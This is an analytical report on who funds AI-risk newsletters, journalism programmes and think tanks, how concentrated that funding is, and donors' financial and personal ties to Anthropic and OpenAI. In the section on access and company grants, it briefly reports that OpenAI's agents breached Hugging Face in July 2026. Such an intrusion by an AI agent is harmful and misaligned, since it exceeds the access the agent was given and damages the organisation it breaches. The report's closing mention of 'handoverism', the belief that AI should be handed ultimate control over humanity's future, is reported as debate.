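A donor-advised fund keeps the donor's name out of public tax filings. The donor gives money to a sponsoring charity, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, takes the tax deduction at once, and later advises the sponsor on where to send it. The sponsor's public tax return lists the grant as the sponsor's own and doesn't show whose account it came from. Recipients can still choose to name these donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists three people who gave through donor-advised funds: Tallinn ($600,000), Likith Govindaiah ($400,000) and Carl Shulman ($100,000).

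Some grants never become public because the recipient asks for privacy. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, was unusually open about its small grants, but Bergal, Zhang and colleagues wrote in one of its payout reports that 52 recipients had asked to be left out. These recipients received $1.41 million, more than a tenth of what the fund paid out in that period. The fund's public database is incomplete for other reasons too. It lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million, while the fund's payout chart shows 823 worth $35.5 million.

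The gaps in grant records are larger for some of the newer and richer funders. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, announced in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but it had not published a list of them by 1 November. Astralis publishes no totals. Manifund's estimate that it would give about $100 million in 2026 comes from a job advertisement, and the $200 million figure for Longview Philanthropy comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Fundraisers and recruiters have some incentive to present ambitious targets, so these figures are weaker evidence than a list of completed grants.

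Manifund tried to bring these records together in Trace, a database it launched in August 2026. Its software collects funders' lists, tax filings and recipients' own disclosures, and anyone can submit a correction. The launch post, *Announcing Trace*, reported that the database covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in more than 4,500 grants. By 1 November it covered $3.5 billion in more than 4,900. Donors may not have given all of the extra $700 million in those under three months, since the total also rises when Manifund finds old grants or revises an estimate.

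Trace is the best single source for most of the organisations discussed here, but it has two weaknesses. First, Manifund includes its own best guesses for funders that don't report their donations. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors for urgent projects, Trace itemises only 9% of an estimated $47 million. Second, AI software assigns most of the labels for the type of work each grant supports, and these can be unreliable. Trace labels a general support grant from Tallinn to the Tarbell Center "training pipelines" and several small donations to it "advocacy". Neither label mentions journalism, and adding up Trace's categories would miss most of what donors spend on publications.

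### Where Coefficient Giving's money goes

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Most of the grants of over $20 million it has ever made for catastrophic risks date from this year.

Nearly all of the growth has gone to organisations that do something other than publish analysis. The grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute add up to about $240 million, roughly a quarter of the year's expected total. Much of the rest pays for technical research, training courses and new organisations.

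A rough estimate of the share for newsletters, journalism programmes, data groups and think tanks can start from the two best-documented recipients. In 2026, Coefficient Giving has awarded Epoch AI the $68 million renewal, $2.7 million for a tracker of data centres and $600,000 for computing, together about 7% of $1 billion. It has given the Tarbell Center $23.1 million since 2022, which would add only another 2% even if all of it dated from this year. If all other such organisations received $50 million between them, a fairly generous guess, the total would reach about 14%. A tenth is therefore a reasonable central estimate for 2026.

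That share depends heavily on a single decision. In 2025, Epoch's $8.6 million was 2.4% of Coefficient Giving's commitments. Its share has roughly tripled because the funder approved three years of money at once and counts the whole sum in the year of approval. The estimate could also be off because Coefficient Giving's description of its $1 billion AI total doesn't mention policy work. The total may exclude some grants to think tanks, in which case these organisations receive somewhat more than the calculation suggests.

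The table gives recorded sums for eight organisations. The sums for the Tarbell Center come from Trace, and those for the Center for AI Safety come from tax filings collected in Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, records the award to the AI Futures Project on its page *Grant to AI Futures Project*, which also lists an award to the Foundation for American Innovation. Manifund shows how much Lightcone Infrastructure has raised on its platform, and the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists the foundation's two grants to that group. The figure for the Centre for the Governance of AI is its award from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

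| Organisation | Relevant work | Recorded sum | What the sum covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data and forecasts | $68 million | One grant, over three years |
| Tarbell Center | Journalism training and Transformer | $26.0 million | All grants in Trace, 2022–26 |
| Center for AI Safety | A newsletter and the commentary site AI Frontiers | $13.0 million | Grants in tax filings, 2023–24 |
| AI Futures Project | Scenarios and forecasts | $2.0 million | One funding round, 2025 |
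| Centre for the Governance of AI | Think tank | $756,000 | One funding round, 2025 |
| Safe AI Forum | Meetings between scientists from different countries | $450,000 | Two grants from one foundation, 2025–26 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | The discussion forum LessWrong | $238,000 | Donations through Manifund only |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Think tank | $189,000 | One grant, 2023 |

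These sums aren't directly comparable. The last five are parts of larger incomes, $500,000 of the AI Futures Project's award was a matching pledge, and the Center for AI Safety's sum pays for technical research and other work as well as publishing. Funders make grants to legal entities, so grant records don't show what a publication inside a larger charity costs. AI Frontiers is funded from its parent's general budget, and Transformer from the Tarbell Center's, so the cost of each is public only if the charity publishes it.

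The Packard Foundation, which a founder of the computer company Hewlett-Packard set up with his wife, is not one of the usual donors. It gave $450,000 over two years for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists. Such grants show that older American foundations sometimes pay for work on AI risk, though this one is less than 1% of the size of Epoch's latest award.

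### How far one donor dominates

The number of funders an organisation has is a poor guide to its independence. Trace lists 11 for the Tarbell Center, and one of them gave $100. A better measure comes from economics, where the Herfindahl–Hirschman index describes how far a few firms dominate a market. To apply it to donations, write each funder's share of the total as a fraction, square it, and add up the squares:

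H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

An organisation with one funder has an H of 1, and one with four equal funders has an H of 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. Dividing 1 by H therefore gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same H. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones, which is appropriate because an organisation can easily survive losing a donor who gives 1% of its funding.

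Manifund lists $25,993,457 in grants to the Tarbell Center from 11 funders. Coefficient Giving gave $23,100,930 (88.9%), Tallinn $2,110,000 (8.1%) and the EA Infrastructure Fund $593,334 (2.3%). The other eight gave the remaining 0.7%. The Herfindahl index (H), which is the sum of the squared shares, is about 0.80. Dividing 1 by H gives 1.25, which means the funding is about as concentrated as it would be with 1.25 funders of equal size.

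Donors other than Coefficient Giving, the largest, have given the center $2.9 million since 2022, an average of about $580,000 a year. That would pay between four and seven of its fellows at current rates, with nothing left for staff, grants to reporters or Transformer. The $10 million for newsrooms that Tani revealed in October is more than three times the total from these other donors.

Donations to Epoch AI are even more concentrated. Its list of donations of $70,000 or more totals about $50.1 million, of which $47.8 million (96%) came from Coefficient Giving. H is 0.91, equivalent to 1.09 funders of equal size. The list includes $22.7 million for October 2026, almost exactly a third of the new $68 million grant, so it appears to cover only the first year's money. Counting the other two years would raise Coefficient Giving's share to about 98%.

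But Epoch also earns money that grant databases don't record. It has done paid or collaborative work with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, the hedge fund Bridgewater, the British government and the EU's AI Office, among others. It names these organisations but doesn't publish what they paid. If its contracts had brought in about $4 million in total, Coefficient Giving would account for the same share of Epoch's income as of the Tarbell Center's. Contract income would make Epoch less dependent on one philanthropist but more dependent on the companies whose products it measures, which is not clearly better.

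Tax filings for 2023 and 2024 show that the Center for AI Safety received $13.0 million from nine funders. The Good Ventures Foundation gave $9.2 million (71%), the Silicon Valley Community Foundation $2.5 million (19%), Georgetown University $361,000, and the other six about $940,000 combined. H, the sum of the squared funding shares, is about 0.54, equivalent to 1.85 equal funders, so the center's funding is less diversified than the number of funders suggests.

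That calculation treats Good Ventures and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as separate donors, but Coefficient Giving recommends grants through both. If it recommended all of the community foundation's grants to the Center for AI Safety, one funder supplied 90% of the total, H rises to 0.81, and the number of equal funders falls to 1.23. The center would then be slightly more dependent on one donor than the Tarbell Center is. The community foundation also manages accounts for many other donors, so the true number could lie between 1.23 and 1.85, and the range can't be narrowed using tax filings. The filings also end before Tallinn's $289,000 grant, which Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety (CAIS)* dates to 2025, but adding it would make little difference.

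The opposite mistake, crediting one donor with another's money, is also possible. Trace credits the Tarbell Center's latest grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $807,000 in September 2026, entirely to Tallinn. That would have been a safe assumption until this year, but some of the grant may have come from Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor. He joined Tallinn as a second donor in the fund's 2026 main round and supplied $29.0 million of the $63.1 million. Lightcone Commons also draws on both men. An organisation with grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving and Lightcone Commons might therefore describe its funding as diverse and still depend mainly on Tallinn and Moskovitz.

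Funding for the field is becoming less concentrated. Manifund's estimates for individual funders total about $566 million for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving gave $409 million, or 72%. (Coefficient Giving's own figure is $351 million. Manifund's is higher because it used the public lists for both of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk funds.) For 2026, the expected total is about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient Giving's share falls to 54%. The number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration rises from 1.8 to 3.0. These totals count some money twice, as when Coefficient Giving supports another grantmaker, but removing it would not reverse the trend.

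Publications may benefit little from the new funders. The largest is the OpenAI Foundation, with an expected $250 million. Its AI programme concentrates on biological and cyber defences, the safety of models and the effects of AI on young people, and it has no application route for work on AI safety. Macroscopic mostly seeks out its own recipients and doesn't answer most proposals. Astralis concentrates on Asia and Europe and takes no unsolicited requests. A newsletter editor in Washington who wants to replace funding from Coefficient Giving can approach more rich organisations than a year ago, but few of them are looking for newsletters to fund.

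Marcus Abramovitch, who gave the Tarbell Center $7,500 in October 2025, disliked how hard it was working to raise money from donors other than Coefficient Giving. He thought such efforts were a kind of tragedy of the commons. His reasoning seems to be that small donors' money is limited, so an organisation that could get a grant from the biggest funder takes money from others that could not. This is a good argument about how to get the most from a fixed pool of donations, but it leaves out editorial independence. A publication that reports on its donor's other grants has more reason to want a second donor than a technical laboratory does, because other scientists can check the laboratory's results.

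### Competing totals

Published totals for the money behind concern about AI risk differ by a factor of more than a hundred, mostly because they include different things.

The narrowest total covers only one funder, Coefficient Giving. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* cites a LessWrong analysis that put the funder's AI safety grants at $336 million from 2017 to 2024, about 12% of the $2.8 billion it had given to all causes. The $336 million is probably too low, because Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2024 alone is $168 million, half of the eight-year total. Its giving has grown fast, but the analysis may have missed part of 2024 or used a stricter definition of AI safety.

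Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and a persistent critic of the field, has published several larger totals. Fortune (2025) reported that she had identified hundreds of groups promoting strict AI regulation or moratoriums, and had traced much of their money to a few donors associated with effective altruism: Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and the FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. By her account, these donors had given more than $1 billion. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

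In posts reproduced on a page of bookmarks called *Test Information Space*, she explains how she reached a total of more than $1 billion. She had published two summaries of grant data, one totalling $500 million and the other $883 million. Neither included the Future of Life Institute's $665 million, so she added it to each and got about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

That one addition more than doubled the smaller total. The $665 million is the paper value of Buterin's gift, which the institute treats much like an endowment. In 2025 the institute made eight grants worth $7.1 million, about 1% of the gift. It also spends money on its own staff and programmes, but the money still in the endowment has not yet paid for any articles or research. Counting the gift is reasonable when estimating the field's wealth, but it considerably inflates an estimate of what donors have spent to spread concern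 about AI.

In October 2026, Weiss-Blatt's *Nearly $3 Billion* gave a new total of $2.879 billion. The total has five components, which mix money already spent, transfers between organisations, and projections of future giving. She left out a further $868.4 million that would have brought the total to about $3.75 billion, which suggests she did not simply add every large number she could find.

Mixing past spending, projections and transfers between organisations in one total is still a problem. Only money already spent can have affected what the public or legislators think now, while a projection indicates how influential the field might become. Transfers cause double counting unless they are subtracted. For example, Coefficient Giving granted $25.6 million in 2025 to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, which has since awarded more than $9 million to individuals and projects. Adding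 both sums may count the same $9 million twice. The Tarbell Center's grants to newsrooms create the same problem on a smaller scale.

Even so, her total is not far from an estimate based on the field's own figures. If Coefficient Giving gave $336 million up to 2024 and $351 million in 2025, its grants come to $687 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $152 million before its 2026 round, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $35 million, and Manifund estimates that five other funders gave $121 million in 2025. Together, these grants come to about $1 billion by the end of 2025. Adding the $1.85 billion that funders expected to give in 2026 brings the sum to about $2.85 billion.

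The close match with Weiss-Blatt's number is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out the Future of Life Institute's gift, everything FTX gave and most smaller donors' giving before 2025, and it counts some money twice. Nearly two thirds of the total is money that donors expected to give in a single year, and recipients had not spent, or even received, much of it when she published. The sum that could have influenced public debate before 2026 is probably closer to $1 billion, and most of that went to technical research and other work with little public audience.

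Trace's total of $3.5 billion is higher than Weiss-Blatt's, which makes hers harder to dismiss as a hostile exaggeration. People in the field built Trace and want donors to use it. Their total includes technical research and estimates for funders that don't report. Weiss-Blatt is one of the field's best-known critics, but she and Trace's makers agree that the amount runs to several billion dollars once recent commitments are included. They disagree about what the money is for. Weiss-Blatt describes an "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem that promotes a belief, while Trace's makers treat the same grants as support for a research field. A grant to Redwood for experiments on controlling AI systems fits the second description much better, while the Tarbell Center could plausibly fit either.

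In *The $43 Billion Machine* (2026), the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, gives a much larger total. It puts the money that a network of donors has "deployed" at $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion publicly pledged, so about 86% of the total has not yet been given. Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, attributes the pledges to Anthropic's founders. The seven founders have promised to give 80% of their wealth to charity, though not necessarily to work on AI risk. Their wealth consists largely of Anthropic shares, so the value of the pledge rises and falls with the company's.

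Much of the $5.9 billion has nothing to do with AI either. Coefficient Giving accounts for $3.9 billion of it. The funder had given $2.8 billion to all causes by 2024 and gave more than $1 billion in 2025, so the Bull Moose Project appears to have counted all of its giving. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. Others include farm animal welfare and global health, and one recipient is the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. The network also includes LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, neither of whom gives mainly to work on existential risk.

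The group's political claims have a similar weakness. Buzzetti wrote that the network had spent $6 billion in support of Democrats and left-wing causes. His organisation's own summary puts political giving at $611 million, about a tenth of that, and the larger figure makes sense only if spending on malaria nets and mathematics research counts as support for left-wing causes. The *New York Post* then used the numbers as evidence that "doomers have been spending a fortune", and the technology blog Pixel Envy called the article deceptive for this in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The Bull Moose figures may be useful for studying how much wealth like-minded donors control, but they are a very poor guide to the budgets of the organisations that write about AI risk. The total that Trace records for the Tarbell Center is 0.9% of Weiss-Blatt's total and 0.06% of the Bull Moose Project's.

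## Financial and personal ties to AI companies

Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports most of the organisations that explain existential risk from AI, were also among the first investors in Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first funding round in May 2021, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. The Swiss funder Macroscopic, then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, also joined the round. FTX invested $500 million the next year, and its administrators sold that stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors.

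Tallinn says his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He believes Anthropic would have raised the money without him, but allows that having sympathetic investors may have helped it recruit its first staff. He also accepts that the safety work he has paid for may not make up for the AI development he helped finance.

### What became of the stakes

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from them, according to their spokesperson (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). A higher share price would no longer make the couple richer, but it could still increase their giving if the nonprofit spends its assets on grants.

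The size of the stake is uncertain. Bass (2026), a critic who accuses Anthropic of building a "regulatory capture machine", claims that the shares went to the Good Ventures Foundation and grew in value from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Such growth is plausible, because Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold between March 2025 and its stock market listing in November 2026. But the couple's spokesperson did not name the nonprofit, and Bass's hostile social media post is poor evidence for either the recipient or the sum.

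Even less is public about Tallinn's holding. Austin Chen, who runs the grants platform Manifund and knows the field's donors well, wrote in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that he suspects both Tallinn and Moskovitz are "pretty leveraged into AI", meaning that much of their wealth depends on it.

### Anthropic's listing and the pledges

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026. The sale brought in $81.3 billion, more than any earlier stock market listing, and at that price the whole company was worth roughly $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and had fallen to $87.64 by the close on 23 November. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) explains how several large charitable pledges depend on the share price. The table recalculates the value of all these pledges at $87.64 a share.

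| Source of the shares | Approximate value | What has to happen before charities receive money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | The company must set out how and when the fund will distribute it |
| Pledges by staff | $21 billion | Restrictions on selling or giving away shares must end, for many staff in spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match of staff pledges | $49 billion | Staff must make the gifts that the company has promised to match |
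| Pledges by the seven co-founders | $118 billion | The founders must choose recipients, and restrictions on some of their shares may last until November 2027 |

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation scheme. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. Its Public Benefit Fund already holds 5% of the company, and the board may add another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a set baseline.

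The co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares is the largest item and the least certain. In its listing filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, used the latest private price in October to value the founders' holdings at about $99 billion, which made the pledge worth nearly $80 billion. Nobody gave anything over the next month, but at the listing price the pledge was then worth $112 billion.

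Work on AI risk may receive very little of this money. Pollard reported that charities working on global health, poverty and animal welfare also hope for a share of it, and that at least one co-founder planned to donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. Mainly, the listing gives donors a public price for their shares and will let them sell those shares on the market once the restrictions end. Until then, staff have few ways to reduce their dependence on Anthropic.

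OpenAI's charitable money also consists mostly of OpenAI shares, so it grows when the company does well. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit that controls it became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. All but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

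### Berger's $40 billion and the "Anthropic Foundation"

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told the news site Semafor in an interview published in September that he expects wealth from AI to add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The estimate comes from a calculation by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She put the combined charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion, and assumed that they would give away 10% each year, or $37 billion.

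The payout rate matters as much as the share prices. American private foundations generally have to distribute only about 5% of their assets a year, a rate that would halve Berger's figure of $37 billion to $18.5 billion. Donor-advised funds have no annual minimum. TNW noted Ransohoff's view that the total could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster. Berger's figure is about 6% of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025. But if donors put 5% of the $37 billion into AI safety, that would be $1.85 billion, as much as Manifund expects the whole field to receive in 2026.

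Smith asked Berger about the impression that Coefficient Giving is the "Anthropic Foundation". "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he replied, adding that his organisation did not have the same personal stakes in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI as others did. Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune did pay for nearly all its past grants, but its ties to Anthropic make his denial less convincing. Its main donors backed Anthropic early, and one of Coefficient Giving's founders now works there. Smith also calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money. Berger doesn't know how much Anthropic's shareholders will give through Coefficient Giving, because each will decide separately. If many of them choose it, the label will become more accurate.

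### Correlated exposure

An organisation has correlated exposure when its donors' wealth depends on the industry it studies. For example, a newsletter with such donors that warns about AI companies loses income if those companies lose value, even if its warnings did not contribute to the fall.

Chen asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading companies will suffer a drastic fall in value or revenue, of perhaps 80%, within two years. One of the people who commented on his question passed on an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude and would have guessed higher. Nobody has a reliable figure, but the effect of such a fall on a budget is easy to work out if donors cut their giving in proportion to their wealth:

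loss = f × (s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + … + sₙeₙ)

Here f is the fall in AI companies' value, s is each funder's share of the organisation's income, and e is the fraction of that funder's wealth in AI companies. The table applies the formula to an invented newsroom with a $3 million annual budget.

| Source of income | Amount | Wealth in AI companies | Loss after an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large donor | $2,100,000 | 50% | $840,000 |
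| Three AI company employees | $450,000 | 100% | $360,000 |
| An older foundation | $300,000 | 10% | $24,000 |
| Subscriptions | $150,000 | 0% | $0 |
| Total | $3,000,000 | | $1,224,000 |

The newsroom loses 41% of its income. With a 10% chance of such a fall, the expected loss is about 4%, but in practice the newsroom will either keep its income or lose enough that it has to dismiss much of its staff. To cover the gap for a year, it would need reserves equal to about five months of normal spending.

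Adding donors can make a newsroom more vulnerable to a crash. Suppose the editor, worried about relying on one person, replaces half of the large donor's money with gifts of $150,000 each from seven more AI company employees. By the Herfindahl measure, the newsroom goes from the equivalent of about two equal funders to about six. But its loss in a crash rises from 41% to 55%, because the new donors all own the same kind of shares. A newsroom with a dozen donors may therefore be less protected against a crash than one with a single donor who made a fortune in something else.

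Donors don't cut their giving in strict proportion to their wealth. After technology shares fell sharply in 2022, Open Philanthropy cut its planned funding for charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from $500 million to $350 million, but the charities still received more than the year before. A donor who gives away a small fraction of a fortune each year can keep giving through a bad market, while an employee whose shares are nearly all she owns may have to stop.

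Donors can also reduce the risk by selling some of their shares and holding other assets. *most donors get risk wrong*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, supports this with a study of around 26,000 American shares since 1926. Most returned less over their lifetimes than one-month Treasury bills, and 4% of companies produced the stock market's entire net gain. Anthropic may be one of the exceptions, but a bad month can hurt a charity that has hired staff in expectation of Anthropic money, even if the company eventually does well.

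TNW concludes that if AI shares fall, the budget for checking AI companies will shrink just as the need for checking them grows. One of Chen's commenters thought instead that funding might be worth less if AI had stalled. Which view is right depends on why the shares fall. If AI systems had stopped improving, the danger would probably be less urgent, and a smaller budget might be enough. But Chen also mentions that a government might shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival's system. Independent reporting would then be needed more, and many of the people who might have paid for it would be much poorer.

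Critics such as Bass suggest that correlated exposure also gives recipients a reason to protect AI companies, since they "cannot afford" to disrupt Anthropic's growth. The sums are probably too small for this to be a direct motive. If the newsroom in the example published a story that cut the value of every AI company by 1%, a loss of many billions of dollars, its own expected income would fall by about $15,000. An editor has far more reason to worry about annoying the donor who provides 70% of the budget. The stronger concern is therefore that a donor with shares in Anthropic may come to see the company sympathetically and choose recipients who agree.

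### Staff and family ties

Holden Karnofsky has closer ties to both a funder and an AI company than almost anyone else in the field. He co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, whose brother Dario is its chief executive. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. At the time, Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships when it published the grant. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after the Amodeis had founded Anthropic. He left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and joined Anthropic in 2025.

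Open Philanthropy disclosed the relationships, which allowed outsiders to judge the grant but could not make its own decision independent. For more than a decade, Karnofsky helped decide what views the largest funder of work on AI risk should hold about AI. The staff he hired and the organisations he supported remained after he left.

Joe Carlsmith made the same move in November 2025, when he went to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes how he joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and eventually led the team that examined the beliefs behind its priorities. One early summary of what the team was investigating was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, although he said he was speaking only for himself. Jacob Trefethen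 left the funder Coefficient Giving for the OpenAI Foundation, where he leads its work on using AI against disease.

Think tanks have similar ties. Allan Dafoe, who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, later joined Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, another early leader of the centre, moved to OpenAI and then to the British government's AI Security Institute. People who make such moves bring knowledge that outsiders lack, and a think tank with former staff at AI companies can quickly find out whether a proposed rule is practical. But a researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to soften criticism of the company, and disclosure policies don't cover jobs that people have yet to apply for.

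Some people leave AI companies to criticise them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later started the AI Futures Project, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel departing employees' shares after the press reported it. His case is good evidence that a financial tie need not silence someone, but also that companies have tried to use such ties to silence people. Few people would have made the same choice, and those who signed could not publicly say that they had.

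### Access and company grants

Companies can also influence outsiders by controlling who sees a model before its release. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has used free computing credits and early access from them. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. A newspaper would normally refuse such a condition, but a testing group that refused might have to wait until the model was public.

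Outside researchers have sometimes had closer access since then. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood Research's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days working on OpenAI's premises, TNW reported. They could not have investigated the breach from public documents. Groups that mainly write about AI need access less than testers do, but they still depend on companies for interviews, early copies of reports and background conversations, which a company can stop providing without giving a reason.

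Anthropic itself gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a campaign group that supports AI safeguards. It also committed $200 million to research on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million to a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, according to Canelakes. None of these programmes is mainly meant to fund newsletters or think tanks on existential risk. But the gift to Public First Action is one and a half times all recorded donations to the Tarbell Center since 2022, so a company that wanted to influence public debate would not need to do so through a small newsroom.

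### AI companies' spending on journalism

OpenAI has made grants to journalism since 2023, when it supported the American Journalism Project, a charity that funds local news. In 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly funded a programme at the Lenfest Institute, which owns *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. The table compares OpenAI's grants, including its share of the Lenfest funding, with donors' support for the Tarbell Center.

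| Donor and recipient | Years | Cash | Credits for AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to the American Journalism Project | From 2023 | $5 million | Up to $5 million |
| OpenAI to the Lenfest Institute | From 2024 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| OpenAI to New York University's journalism school | From 2023 | $395,000 | None |
| Coefficient Giving to the Tarbell Center | 2022–26 | $23.1 million | None |
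| Jaan Tallinn to the Tarbell Center | 2022–26 | $2.1 million | None |

OpenAI's cash grants total $7.9 million, about a third of what Coefficient Giving has given the Tarbell Center. Credits, counted at their stated value, bring OpenAI's total to $15.4 million, but the company can provide them for far less than their stated value, and newsrooms can spend them only on OpenAI's products.

The two donors also fund different things. OpenAI has spent most of its money helping local newsrooms experiment with AI, for example in searching archives or selling advertisements. Its grant to New York University was for a programme on journalism ethics. Coefficient Giving pays to train people to report on AI and funds some of their reporting, which more directly affects how many stories about AI risk appear. A newsroom that relies on OpenAI's tools may become reluctant to offend the company, but that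 influence would be broader and harder to detect in any particular article.

Grants are a small part of the money that passes from OpenAI to publishers. Its licensing agreement with News Corp, owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year, which is over six times the total of the cash grants in the table. OpenAI also paid for Axios, which covers the company closely, to open newsrooms in four American cities. These are business deals, and publishers can argue that they are simply charging for something valuable. Still, the largest payments to news organisations come from the companies they cover, which matters when assessing complaints that philanthropists are buying coverage of AI.

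### OpenAI's subpoenas

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, most of which had criticised it or opposed its plan to restructure. They included the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the AI policy group Encode and the San Francisco Foundation, which had helped organise charities against the restructuring. Anthropic has since pledged $50 million to the San Francisco Foundation for local nonprofits.

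OpenAI issued the subpoenas in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, over its move away from its nonprofit origins. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from people and organisations outside the dispute. If a recipient objects, the side that wants the documents must ask a judge to enforce the demand. Even a successful objection usually requires a lawyer, which is a serious expense for a group with a handful of staff but not for OpenAI.

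Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the demands as a normal part of litigation. He said that several organisations had joined the campaign against the restructuring after Musk sued, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were working with Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied that Musk did not fund the group. He said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner with a demand for his private messages to California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also asked about SB 53, a California law on the safety of advanced AI that Encode had supported and that had little to do with Musk's lawsuit. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to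 about the restructuring. He said he would happily have told OpenAI that he had no money from Musk if it had asked. Johnston later reported that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of the dispute. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". OpenAI complained about an NBC News story on the subpoenas.

OpenAI had some reason to ask about funding. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and several of the field's main donors have held shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. But finding out who funds a watchdog does not require a list of the journalists it has spoken to. The breadth of the demands supports the recipients' view that OpenAI wanted to learn about its critics' campaigns or make them more expensive, but does not prove it. The episode also showed that small organisations can be vulnerable to legal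 pressure from a company even if they do not depend on its money, and grants alone do not remove that weakness.

### Can a movement with these ties oppose the industry?

Connor Williams argues that effective altruism can't lead the effort to stop AI companies because it has grown too close to them and too willing to hand the future to AI. He says "humanists" should lead it instead. His essay appeared in AI Frontiers on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

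The ties described above support the charge of closeness. Effective altruists helped to finance Anthropic, work there and expect its shares to pay for their charities. Its leaders now keep some distance from the movement. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) notes that people consider Dario Amodei a key figure in the movement's early days, though he now denies any link. The ties through share ownership and marriage remain despite his denial.

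The charge about handing over the future concerns beliefs, and would matter even if nobody owned shares. In a follow-up published on 5 December, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. He says this view is mainstream among effective altruists, and cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. Amodei has rejected the idea, but Williams considers it a fair inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

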